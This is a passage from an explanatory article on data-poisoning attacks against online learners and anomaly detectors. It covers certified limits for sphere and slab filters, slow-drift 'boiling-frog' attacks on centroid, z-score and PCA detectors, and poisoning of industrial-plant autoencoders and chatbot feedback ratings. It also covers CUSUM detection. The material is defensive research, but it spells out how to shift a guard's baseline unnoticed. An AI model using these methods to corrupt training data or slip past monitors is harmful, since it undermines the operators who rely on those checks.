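L_clean is the model's average loss on the clean data, and ρ is the number of poisoned examples per clean one. (A ρ of 3% means that 2.9% of all examples are poisoned, and a ρ of 30% means that 23% are.) The attacker raises a given model's total loss the most by putting all the poison at the accepted point where that model's loss is highest. The total is then L_clean plus ρ times the loss at that point. The learner chooses the model with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together, so its total can't exceed the smallest value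 of this sum across all models. Losses are never negative, so the chosen model's L_clean can't exceed that value either.

The search for this limit alternates between finding the worst accepted point for the current model and adjusting the model to that point, so it produces an attack as well as the limit. If the attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, the limit is tight.

The certificate rests on some demanding assumptions:

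- The loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data.
- The guard removes so few important clean examples that filtering barely changes the model.
- The loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, with no false low points in which training could get stuck. Neural networks fail this condition.
- The person computing it has the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore offer it as a tool for the design stage and not as a guarantee for a system in use.

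They tested the sphere and slab together, with thresholds that removed about 30% of the clean data and with the true centroids, which a real operator can only estimate. On two sets of images, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even at a ρ of 30%. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. On IMDB film reviews, however, a ρ of 3% raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, and most are irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, which gives the attacker a lot of room inside the accepted region.

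Simpler attacks, such as copying clean examples with the wrong label, did much less damage to the image classifiers, so a designer who tested only those would have learned little about the worst case.

The certificates also depended heavily on centroids computed from clean data. When Steinhardt and colleagues computed the centroids from the poisoned data instead, an attack with a ρ of 30% raised the error on the handwritten digits from 1% to 40%, because the poison moved a centroid and so rotated the slab. They could still certify both image sets up to a ρ of 5%.

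In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain much of the difference in damage between datasets by three quantities, measured along the direction the classifier uses: the distance between the classes, the spread within each class, and the width of the accepted region. For handwritten 6s and 9s, the distance between the classes was 6.9 times the spread, and 3% poison raised the error by 2.7 points with no defence. For the Enron emails, the distance was 1.2 times the spread, and the error rose by 31.9 points.

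Applying the sphere and slab defences to Enron made the accepted region about a tenth as wide relative to the distance between the classes. The attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without a defence. The defences limited which points the attacker could add, but they couldn't change how close together Enron's classes are, which seems to have mattered more.

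### How quickly can an attacker reach a chosen model?

These certificates concern a learner that trains to completion on a whole dataset. Wang and colleagues asked about one that takes a single step per example. Their semi-online attacker, who cares only about the final model, tries to bring it close to a target model θ*. The learner uses logistic regression, a linear classifier whose update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\frac{y_t\,x_t}{1+\exp(y_t\,\theta_t^\top x_t)}$$

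The fraction's denominator is always positive, so an example moves the parameters in the direction of x if it is labelled +1 and in the opposite direction if it is labelled −1. To move the model in a chosen direction, an attacker needs accepted examples whose updates point that way.

A norm limit, which accepts any example whose length is at most R, always provides them. Its accepted region is a ball around the origin, and a ball contains short examples pointing in every direction. The attacker can aim each example at the target and so remove at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. The number of examples needed to get within a distance δ of the target is then at most about

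$$K = C\,\log\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\delta}\right)$$

where λ is the length of the target vector and C depends on R and the learning rate. Suppose each example closes 10% of the gap. Then 44 examples leave less than 1% of it, and 88 leave less than 0.01%. A lower R slows the attack, because C grows roughly as 1/R when R is small, but no positive R makes the target unreachable.

The centroid rule (Wang and colleagues' name for the sphere) and the slab can do better, because their accepted regions need not include the origin. They proved two conditions for each, assuming that the operator computed the centroids from clean data:

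| Rule | The attacker can reach the target quickly if | No number of examples reaches the target if |
|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | always | never |
| Centroid | the radius is larger than the distance from the origin to either centroid | typical examples of both classes push away from the target, and the radius is too small to admit any that push towards it |
| Slab | the slab for either class contains the origin | neither slab reaches the origin, and the target lies in the direction that both slabs exclude |

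Whether a fixed slab stops an attacker from lowering a weight depends on whether it reaches past the origin. Suppose positive examples average +3 on a single feature, negative ones average −3, and the slab extends 2 either side of each centroid. The guard then accepts positive examples only between 1 and 5 and negative ones only between −5 and −1, all of which raise the model's weight on this feature. An attacker can't lower the weight, however many examples they send. If the slab extends 4 either side, a positive example at −1 gets through and lowers the weight. A fixed guard can therefore control the direction of the sum, but only by excluding a direction completely. With the narrower slab, an attacker can still raise the weight too far or interfere with other features that the slab ignores.

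Between these two conditions, the outcome varies a lot. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model's single parameter starts at 0.5 and the attacker wants to move it to 1. An attacker who can send any value up to 10 needs only one example. If the guard accepts only the value 10, the attacker needs at least 8 examples. If it accepts only 20, the attacker needs at least 551, because logistic regression barely reacts to examples it already classifies confidently. If it accepts only 2.5, the first example moves the parameter to 1.058, after which it can never reach exactly 1. This counts as a failed attack in the theory, although a real attacker would probably be satisfied with 1.058.

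### When honest data can undo the poison

The fully-online attacker tries to cause errors throughout training, but training on clean examples keeps undoing the damage. Wang and colleagues constructed two tasks to show how much this recovery depends on the task. In both, the defence was a norm limit of 1, which is weak by the analysis above, and the attacker could add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

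In the easy task, every input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. A single clean example is enough to learn the task, and can undo the effect of a poisoned one. Wang and colleagues proved that the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples, or one error per poisoned example.

In the hard task there are 10,000 features, and each clean example has only one nonzero feature, so the model learns about only one of its 10,000 parameters from it. A poisoned example can spread its permitted length over 1,000 features. As long as at least 1,000 parameters are not yet negative, each poisoned example lowers the sum of all the parameters by at least 15.8, while ten clean examples raise the sum by at most 5.2. With probability above 99%, the attacker causes errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. The guard and the attacker's budget are the same in both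 tasks, so a threshold's success with one model is little evidence that it will work with another.

### The experiments

Wang and colleagues then tested the three rules on tumour records with 9 features, IMDB reviews reduced to 100 features, and two image sets with 784 features each, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and the other of bags and sandals. They set aside clean data to compute the centroids.

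In the semi-online tests, the attacker's target was the exact reverse of the model that clean data would have produced. The attacker added 80 examples to the 400 tumour records, 200 to the 10,000 reviews, and 100 to each set of 8,000 images, always at the end of the stream. With loose thresholds, the best attacks came close to reversing the model in most cases, even where the poison made up only 1–2% of the data. The slab was the strongest rule, and in some settings it excluded the target entirely while keeping 70–80% of the clean examples. With tight thresholds, some attacks that the theory predicted would be quick ran out of examples, but they succeeded when the learning rate was higher.

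In the fully-online tests, one example in ten was poisoned, at random positions in streams of 400 or 1,000 examples. The slab again gave the lowest error on every dataset, and the norm limit generally gave the highest. The centroid rule beat the norm limit on three datasets but not on IMDB. The tumour classifier recovered quickly from poison, while the IMDB classifier under the weaker rules made more errors than there were poisoned examples. Results were similar when the share of poison doubled to 20%.

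### Do these results carry over to neural networks?

All of these results concern linear classifiers, and the main ones date from 2017 and 2019. Later work on neural networks suggests that small steps that the defence accepts are still dangerous, though it rarely tests the same rules.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, attacked ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, protected by a fixed cap on gradient length. With a cap of 10, one poisoned batch lowered its accuracy from 83.4% to 72.1%, and a cap of 1 removed the effect. They then used 1,000 smaller steps that left accuracy at 82.1% but made the network fragile. One further step, on a clean batch, lowered accuracy to 27.7%. After that step, accuracy was 69.5% under a cap of 1 and 81.0% under a cap of 0.1.

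The attacker in that test could manipulate gradients directly, as a dishonest participant might in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send in their changes. When the attacker could only alter training images slightly, the final step lowered accuracy by about 12 points at most, and by about 6 when a tenth of each batch was poisoned. These drops are much smaller, but anyone watching the accuracy would still have had no warning.

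Limiting how far the parameters move doesn't necessarily limit the damage, either. In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) studied an attacker who can change the labels in a stream, which is a stronger power than adding data. The model settles somewhere on the line between the honest model and the attacker's target. If the target is the reverse of the honest model, accuracy hardly changes at first, then collapses as the model passes the halfway point. They proved this for a linear model with very large batches and saw a similar collapse in three unguarded neural networks. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations might therefore be harmless in one system but make accuracy collapse in another that was already near such a point.

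Certificates for neural networks now exist too. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) bounds the values that an attacker could have given each parameter, widening the bounds at every training step. If poisoned examples can take any value, the method works only when the learner clips each example's gradient. In one test on retinal scans, an attacker had to mislabel about 600 of the 6,000 examples in each batch before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the model before fine-tuning.

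These intervals never narrow, so if a model keeps learning indefinitely, the guarantee eventually becomes too loose to be useful. Sosnin and colleagues also assume the worst possible poisoning of every parameter at once. No real attack can achieve this, so the actual damage should be below their limits.

Filters have had mixed results in tests on neural networks. The attack in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) withstood a filter based on each example's estimated influence on the model, but Sever, a filter that detects unusual patterns in the gradients, weakened it considerably.

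### The cost of a tighter threshold

Tightening the threshold reduces the damage in the running-mean example, but each further tightening helps less. The table assumes that the honest data are normal and that an attacker who controls 10% of the stream always sends the highest accepted value.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Honest updates accepted | Attacker's share of accepted updates | Where the mean settles |
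|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.7% | 10.0% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 95.4% | 10.4% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 68.3% | 14.0% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 22.5% | 0.11 |

Because the attacker knows the threshold, tightening it rejects none of the attacker's updates but more and more of the honest ones. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 discards almost half of the remaining honest data and reduces the shift only from 0.14 to 0.11.

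This trimming leaves a running mean intact because the honest data are symmetric, so their average stays the same. It can harm a classifier more, because the unusual examples it removes may be the ones that contain new information. Without them, the classifier learns slowly and recovers slowly from poison. In the two tasks that Wang and colleagues constructed, every clean example has a norm of exactly 1. If the operator lowered the norm limit to 0.9, the guard would reject all the clean data and the model would learn only from the attacker's.

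Clipping has a similar drawback. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) criticises it for treating poisoned and clean examples alike, and Pang and colleagues found that it slowed training. A filter can do net harm if it removes clean data and misses the poison. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), most defences left the model less accurate than no defence when the poison was fully stealthy. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes attacks built to get past several filters.

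In the fully-online experiments, Wang and colleagues compared thresholds that kept 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the clean examples. Error was usually lowest at 70% or 90%. Thresholds in that range are a reasonable place to start, but they are far stricter than a threshold of 3 standard deviations and would discard 10% to 30% of honest updates even when nobody is attacking.

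## What happens when the baseline learns from the data it admits?

If the baseline learns from accepted updates, an attacker can shift the baseline as well as the model. Each accepted update pulls the baseline's centre slightly towards it. The accepted region moves with the centre, so the attacker's next update can lie slightly further out and still pass. This is called a slow-drift attack, or a boiling-frog attack after the myth that a frog won't jump out of gradually heated water.

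In the running mean example, an attacker sends every update, the learning rate is 0.01 and the threshold is 3 standard deviations. A fixed guard would keep the estimate from rising more than 3 standard deviations above the original mean, because it accepts nothing higher. If the guard instead measures distance from the running mean, the attacker can send a value 3 standard deviations above the current mean each time, and every update moves the mean by 0.03 standard deviations. The mean moves 3 standard deviations after 100 updates and 30 after 1,000. With an original mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, the baseline would reach 200 after 1,000 updates, and the guard would reject a legitimate 50 as an extreme outlier.

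Operators accept this risk because normal behaviour changes. Network traffic varies with the time of day, and malware evolves enough that defenders use separate machine-learning tools to detect the change. Those tools may also be targets, and *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks on them. Freezing the baseline would stop the drift attack, but the baseline would gradually go out of date.

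### How fast can the centre move?

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how quickly an attacker can shift the baseline of a very simple detector. The detector stores the average of past data, called the centroid, and accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed radius r of that average. It starts with n clean points and adds every accepted point to the average. The attacker wants it to accept one particular point, such as a malicious web request, that currently lies outside that radius.

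The attacker's best single move is to send a point exactly on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the target. Such a point lies one radius from the centre. If the detector keeps all its data, the first attack point is one of n + 1 and moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of a radius, the second moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. Write D for the total displacement, in radii, after i attack points:

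$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Solving for i gives the number of points the attacker needs:

$$i \ge n\,(e^{D}-1)$$

The number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the centre has to move. With n = 1,000, moving it by one radius takes about 1,700 points, three radii take about 19,100, and ten take about 22 million. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph first proved this exponential growth in 2006, and it seems to strongly favour the defender.

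The detector is just as slow to follow legitimate changes in the data. If it has already averaged 100,000 points and normal behaviour then shifts to a new level, the centre needs another 100,000 points to get halfway there. With a baseline that adapts this slowly, the operator might as well have used a fixed one.

A detector that has to keep up with change must forget old data. The simplest way is to hold the weight of each new point at 1/n, which makes the centroid a running mean with a learning rate of 1/n. With n = 1,000 it gets halfway to a new level in about 700 points. But every attack point now moves the centre by the same 1/n of a radius, so

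$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

An attacker now needs 3,000 points instead of 19,100 to move the baseline three radii, and 10,000 instead of 22 million to move it ten. A larger n slows the attack, but it also slows the baseline's response to legitimate change by the same factor.

### Does it matter which data the detector forgets?

Kloft and Laskov also considered detectors that store a window of n actual points and delete one whenever a new one comes in. They proved in an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) that deleting a random point gives the same i/n on average. If the attacker sends every point, a direct calculation shows that deleting the oldest point eventually makes the centre move about twice as fast, because the oldest point is always the one furthest behind.

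A more promising idea is to delete the stored point nearest to the new one. An attacker who keeps sending similar points would then mostly overwrite their own earlier poison, and the honest points elsewhere in the window would survive. Kloft and Laskov simulated this with a window of 100 points, 500 attack points and data of 2 to 100 dimensions. The displacement still grew linearly. In low dimensions the attack was about as slow as against a detector that keeps every point, at least in the range simulated, but it sped up as the number of dimensions increased, and in high dimensions this rule was a worse defence than the plain running mean.

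This is because the attacker gains most from a new point that lies far ahead of the one it replaces, and in high dimensions even the nearest stored point is far away, which leaves room for a large step.

### Honest data pull the centre back

In the cases so far, the attacker has sent every update. That could happen during a quiet hour, or on a per-user model such as a face template that updates at each login, but a shared system usually receives honest data as well.

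Suppose the attacker's share is ε and the honest points average zero, where the centre started. Once the centre has moved by D, an attack point pulls it forward by one radius' worth and an average honest point pulls it back by D. The expected displacement therefore follows

$$E(D_{i+1}) = E(D_i) + \frac{1}{n}\Big[\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\,E(D_i)\Big]$$

The movement stops when the two pulls balance, at

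$$D = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

An attacker who controls 5% of the stream can move the centre by up to 0.053 radii, with 20% by up to 0.25 radii, and with 50% by up to one radius. A longer attack can't move it further, because the limit doesn't depend on i. In one of Kloft and Laskov's simulations, with an attacker share of 5% and a window of 100,000, the centre followed the predicted curve closely for 500,000 updates.

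This guarantee is stronger than the exponential one, and it makes the moving baseline look much less dangerous. With a threshold of 3 standard deviations and a 10% share of the data, an attacker could shift the running mean by up to 0.3 standard deviations under a fixed guard. Under a moving guard with a fixed spread, the limit is 3 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.33, so the feedback loop adds only about a tenth to the damage.

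The formula also gives the minimum share an attacker needs. To reach a target D radii outside the sphere, the attacker has to move the centre by D radii, which requires a share of at least D/(1 + D). A target 0.18 radii outside requires about 15%.

### When the guard starts to reject honest data

The balance depends on the guard still accepting the honest points. As the centre moves away, some of them fall outside the sphere on the far side. The guard rejects these points, so the ones that would have pulled the centre back hardest no longer affect it.

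If the honest data are normally distributed, the threshold is 3 standard deviations and the spread is held fixed, the honest data pull the centre back more strongly until it has moved about 2.1 standard deviations, and then more weakly. An attacker who supplies roughly a third of the stream, well short of a majority, can push the centre past that point, after which the honest data can no longer stop it from drifting further.

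There is a warning, though. With the centre 2.1 standard deviations out, the guard rejects about 18% of honest updates, compared with 0.27% at the start. Kloft and Laskov turned this into a defence. The operator tracks the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of honest points that the detector rejects, and if it exceeds a limit α, stops the learning and reloads a safe earlier state. For honest data that are symmetric along the direction of attack, they proved that the expected displacement then stays below

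$$\frac{\varepsilon+\alpha(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)}$$

When α = 0, this equals the earlier limit. With a share of 5% and α = 0.5%, the limit rises from 0.053 to 0.058, so a strict cap on false alarms preserves nearly all of the guarantee.

If the cap is too low, ordinary fluctuations keep switching the learning off, and if it is too high, the attack goes unnoticed. Kloft and Laskov chose 0.5% after measuring the highest false-alarm rates over ten runs of 10,000 updates each, for a range of attacker's shares.

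The operator of a live system also has to know which rejections are false alarms. In the experiments, the team could test the detector after every update on 500 clean requests they had set aside. For live use, they suggest holding new data back, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate. But some of that data may come from the attacker. If the operator counted all rejections, anyone could halt the learning by sending junk, so the safest measurement uses trusted data.

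### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested all of this on ten days of web requests recorded at a research institute in Berlin. They drew 2,950 normal requests at random from about 145,000 and added 69 malicious ones made with 20 exploits, inputs that take control of vulnerable software. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences in it. They set its radius so that it rejected 0.1% of normal requests.

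An attacker who controlled all the traffic had to send only enough points to replace between 2% and 35% of a 250-request window with the nearest-point rule, depending on the exploit. The centre moved at about half the speed that theory gives for the running mean, partly because real requests can't be placed at exactly the best positions.

Kloft and Laskov calculated the critical share for each of the 20 exploits, assuming an attacker with limited traffic. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the sphere, so the shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Fifteen of the exploits required at least 13%.

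They then simulated attacks with the nearest and the furthest exploit:

| Exploit | Distance outside the sphere | Predicted critical share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest (ALT-N WebAdmin) | 0.058 radii | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Furthest (IIS 5.0 WebDAV) | 0.179 radii | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions were impressively accurate. Less reassuringly, all 20 exploits lay so close to normal traffic that an attacker needed only a modest share of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov point out that 15 per cent of a major website's traffic would be very expensive to produce. On a small site, though, it might cost almost nothing. With a window of 1,000 requests, the attacker needs that share only for as long as it takes to send a few thousand requests.

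### A spread that learns is worse

Kloft and Laskov kept the radius fixed because operators usually tune it by hand, and because an attacker could also target a radius that was updated from the data. Many guards do update their measure of spread from the data. The z-score guard described earlier updates its standard deviation along with its mean, which makes poisoning much more dangerous. The figures below are calculated from the definitions, not taken from experiments. They assume a small learning rate and a guard that keeps accepting honest updates.

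Suppose the attacker sends as many high values as low ones, so that the mean stays still, and places each at the edge of the accepted region, k standard deviations out. Write s² for the baseline's variance and σ² for the true variance of the honest data. On average, one update changes the baseline to

$$s^2_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,s^2 + \eta\,\big[\varepsilon k^2 s^2 + (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma^2\big]$$

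The attacker's term contains s² itself. A wider baseline lets the attacker send more extreme values, and these widen it further. If εk² is below 1, the variance settles at

$$s^2 = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon k^2}\;\sigma^2$$

If εk² is above 1, the variance grows without limit. For a threshold of 3, this happens once the attacker's share exceeds one ninth. Even at a share of 10%, just below that limit, the variance settles at nine times its true value. The standard deviation therefore triples, and the guard accepts values up to 9 true standard deviations from the mean. With a learning rate of 0.03 and a share of 20%, the variance would eventually double about every 29 updates.

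An attacker who puts every value on the same side does better still, because the mean and the spread then move together. The same calculation gives

$$s^2 = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{1-\varepsilon-\varepsilon k^2}\;\sigma^2$$

which has no limit once ε reaches 1/(1 + k²). For a threshold of 3 that is exactly 10%, the same share at which a cluster of identical outliers could always mask itself in a large sample.

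The false-alarm stop doesn't catch this attack when the accepted region widens fast enough to keep honest updates inside it as its centre moves. If only the centre moved, honest updates would start to fall outside the region, and the guard would reject them as false alarms. With the wider region, the guard rejects fewer honest updates than before, so the false-alarm rate falls and an operator watching it would conclude that the guard was working unusually well.

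Computing the baseline from the median and median absolute deviation (MAD) of a window of recent accepted updates breaks the loop. Neither statistic depends on how far out an extreme value lies, so the attacker gains no extra influence over the baseline from the more extreme values that a wider region admits. The table shows the highest value that a guard with a threshold of 3 ends up accepting when honest data is normally distributed, measured in true standard deviations above the honest mean.

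| Attacker's share | Mean and standard deviation, poison on both sides | Mean and standard deviation, poison on one side | Median and MAD, poison on one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 8% | 5.4 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 9.0 | no limit | 3.6 |
| 20% | no limit | no limit | 4.5 |

The median and MAD stop small accepted errors from building on each other. In an online guard, this is a better reason to use them than their resistance to very extreme values, which a guard with a good baseline would reject anyway. They still fail if the attacker supplies more than half of the window, which takes fewer points when the window is short.

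### Boiling frogs on a real network

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports network experiments that exploit the same weakness in many dimensions. The target detector looks for unusual traffic on a backbone network, the high-capacity links that join major sites. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the data vary most. The detector treats variation along the top four directions as normal and raises an alarm if too much of the traffic lies outside them. It relearns these directions from each week's data.

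The attacker plans to flood one route through the network next week. This week, they add junk traffic to that route from a single compromised site, varying the amount widely. PCA models normal traffic using the directions in which the data varies most, so the junk traffic shifts the model towards the poisoned route. The detector then treats the flood as normal traffic.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on traffic measured every five minutes on Abilene, a network with 12 sites. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic along the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. These attacks took one week. In the boiling-frog attack, the attacker increased the junk traffic by 5% each week, and after three weeks a flood had a 50% chance of going undetected.

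Spreading the poison out over time also greatly reduces the junk traffic needed and makes the attack only moderately longer, according to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a 2009 study. When a detector retrains each week, the attacker can start each week from the updated baseline, so no single step has to be large.

Letting PCA use more than four directions didn't protect the detector. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, replaced ordinary PCA with a version based on robust statistics. Poisoning distorted the ordinary model substantially but had little effect on the robust one, which also kept a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms. This fits the calculation above, since ordinary PCA ranks directions by variance, which the attacker inflates. The robust version reduces the damage from poisoning but doesn't rule it out.

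Slow drift affects more than traffic detectors. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) used it to show the limits of anomaly detection in network coordinate systems, which give each computer a position so that others can estimate how long a message will take to reach it.

### Are neural detectors harder to boil?

The detectors so far can be analysed with a few lines of algebra. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) asked whether slow drift also works against a neural network that monitors industrial equipment. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Once trained on normal sensor readings, it reconstructs similar readings well and strange ones badly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. The operator regularly retrains the network on readings that raised no alarm.

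The data came from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore that researchers built for security experiments. In a typical attack, someone fakes the reading from a water-level sensor so that the control system keeps filling a tank that is already full. Beforehand, the attacker poisons the detector by faking the same sensor's readings in small steps, until the detector no longer flags the reading used in the attack. The attacker knows everything about the detector but must not trigger an alarm while poisoning it, and the retrained detector must not raise alarms on normal data.

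None of the ten attacks worked at full size. When Kravchik and Shabtai scaled them down, four succeeded. Three of those failed once the detector also monitored two more related sensors. The fourth had needed no poison because it was already below the alarm threshold, and it failed when they halved the threshold.

They suggested that the physics of the water system protected the detector, because water level, inflow and pump activity constrain one another and a false level would contradict the other readings. They also thought the network's small size might help, since the attacker couldn't change its few parameters without worsening its performance on normal data.

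A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) returned to the same plant with seven of the attacks and got different results, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. The simpler of their two methods, which moves the fake signal step by step from normal towards the target, succeeded for six of the seven attacks whether the detector looked at 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings at a time. The seventh attack needed only one or two poisoned sequences at the default alarm threshold, but when the team halved the threshold, it succeeded only against the detector that looked at 2 readings at a time. The successful attacks took between 1 and 39 poisoned sequences.

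The exact reason the results differ is unclear. The team had no access to the plant and didn't know the true readings during the attacks, so in 2021 they rebuilt the attacks by applying the same changes to normal data. They had also changed the network and its training. Extra sensors can't fully explain the difference, because one attack that had failed in 2020 against a detector with four particular sensors succeeded in 2021 against a detector with the same four. The claim that these detectors resist poisoning now looks too strong, though they seem harder to poison than a running mean.

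On artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues found that an attacker with unlimited time could get the detector to accept any target except values that the network's last layer couldn't produce. Many of these attacks needed poisoned data several times the size of the original training set. In practice an attacker may not have enough time, because real changes in the plant can undo the poison and a human operator may notice something odd.

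Three changes made the attacks harder:

- Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, on readings scaled to a range of 1, made some attacks fail and others slower. The threshold could go as low as 0.05 on this data without causing false alarms.
- Longer stretches of data usually forced the attacker to use more poison. Detection of the plant's attacks got slightly worse, with the F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, falling from 0.85 to 0.82.
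- Two detectors that looked at different lengths of data, either of which could raise the alarm, were much stronger than one. For one artificial target the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences against the first detector alone and 5 against the second, but 62 against both together.

The last result is encouraging because the attacker has to find steps that both detectors accept. But it comes from artificial signals and one pair of detectors, and the attacker eventually succeeded.

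All of these tests used recorded or artificial signals, which can't react to a false reading. In a real plant, the control system responds by opening a valve or stopping a pump, which changes the readings on other sensors. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, extended the work to a simulated chemical plant that does respond, and report that such systems are hard to poison. A model that learns from user feedback has less of this protection, because no physical law connects one person's thumbs-up to another's, so an attacker can usually change one signal without disturbing the rest.

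## How can a guard tell an attack from a real change?

A guard often can't tell an attack from a real change using only the stream of updates, because both can produce the same data. When they do, the guard needs information from another source.

Real change in the data over time is called concept drift. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) classifies it partly by speed. Sudden drift happens at once, incremental drift passes through intermediate stages, and gradual drift alternates between old and new behaviour until the old disappears. Old behaviour can also come back.

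A guard that ignores drift will reject honest updates once the data changes. Suppose the honest updates in the earlier example move from an average of 50 to an average of 70, still with a standard deviation of 5. A fixed guard that accepts 35 to 65 now rejects 84% of them. Those it accepts are unusually low, so a running mean that learns from them settles at about 62 instead of 70. A moving baseline would catch up with the change, but it would just as readily follow an attacker who sent the same values. Kloft and Laskov's remedy of halting learning when false alarms rise doesn't resolve this, because a real change raises false alarms too.

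Korycki and Krawczyk point out that an attacker can fake a drift so that the model adapts to it, or slow the model's response to a real one. Many drift detectors track the classifier's error rate. When the rate starts to rise, the system stores recent examples, and if it keeps rising, the system replaces the classifier with a new one trained on those examples. An attacker who triggers the detector can therefore get the classifier replaced and supply part of the new one's training data.

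### When the two streams are identical

If a tenth of a chatbot's ratings suddenly start to favour very short answers, the cause may be a group of users who have begun to read the answers on their phones. It may also be an attacker who controls a tenth of the ratings and sends exactly what those users would have sent. The stream is the same in both cases, so a guard that uses only the stream must treat them the same way. If such a guard adapts to 95% of these real changes, it will also adapt to 95% of the attacks that imitate them.

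Huber's contamination model shows which changes an attacker can imitate. Let P₀ be the old distribution of honest updates and P₁ the distribution after a real change. The attacker needs a distribution Q for which

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P_0 + \varepsilon\,Q = P_1$$

An attacker who supplies a proportion ε of the updates can imitate any change that makes no kind of update rarer by more than a proportion ε. With a 10% share, for example, the change must leave at least 90% of every old kind of update in place. The attacker can't exactly imitate the move from 50 to 70, because it makes values near 50 much rarer and the attacker can't remove honest data. On a per-user model, someone who has taken over the account may control the whole stream and can then imitate any change.

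The streams don't have to match perfectly. For any rule,

$$\big|P(\text{adapt}\mid\text{attack}) - P(\text{adapt}\mid\text{change})\big| \le \text{TV}$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two explanations give to any event in the stream. If it is 0.05, a guard that adapts to 95% of real changes will adapt to at least 90% of the attacks. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to control systems, using a likelihood-based test on the whole observed path to define what counts as stealthy.

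A normal rate of alarms doesn't rule out an attack either. According to *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021), an attacker who knows an industrial detector's settings can deliberately set off about as many alarms as ordinary noise would.

Korycki and Krawczyk built a drift detector and report that it resists poisoning well. Their result is compatible with the argument above, because a detector can learn to recognise attacks, but only those that differ from real drift in some way.

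### Tests that add up small deviations

Many attacks do leave a trace, but it is too small to notice in any single update. The usual way to find it is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which factories have long used to monitor production. Write y for an update's z-score, which is positive above the mean and negative below it. The test keeps a running total

$$C_i = \max\big(0,\; C_{i-1} + y_i - k\big)$$

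and raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is subtracted at every step so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. A second total does the same for deviations below the mean.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After seven normal values, the mean rises to about 56.5. None of the next eight values crosses the 3-standard-deviation limit, but a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises an alarm at the fifth.

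The table shows the average number of updates before each test raises an alarm. The first row gives the time between false alarms. The figures come from the textbook chapter, except the 0.25 row, which comes from JMP, a maker of statistics software.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Limit of 3 on each value | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
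| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects small shifts much sooner than the simple limit and raises fewer false alarms. The simple limit is slightly faster for large shifts, so operators often run both. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the operator most wants to catch. For that shift, no other chart with the same time between false alarms is faster on average.

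An attacker can choose a different shift, though. Adding up the formula over n updates shows that the test stays silent only if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \;\le\; h + kn$$

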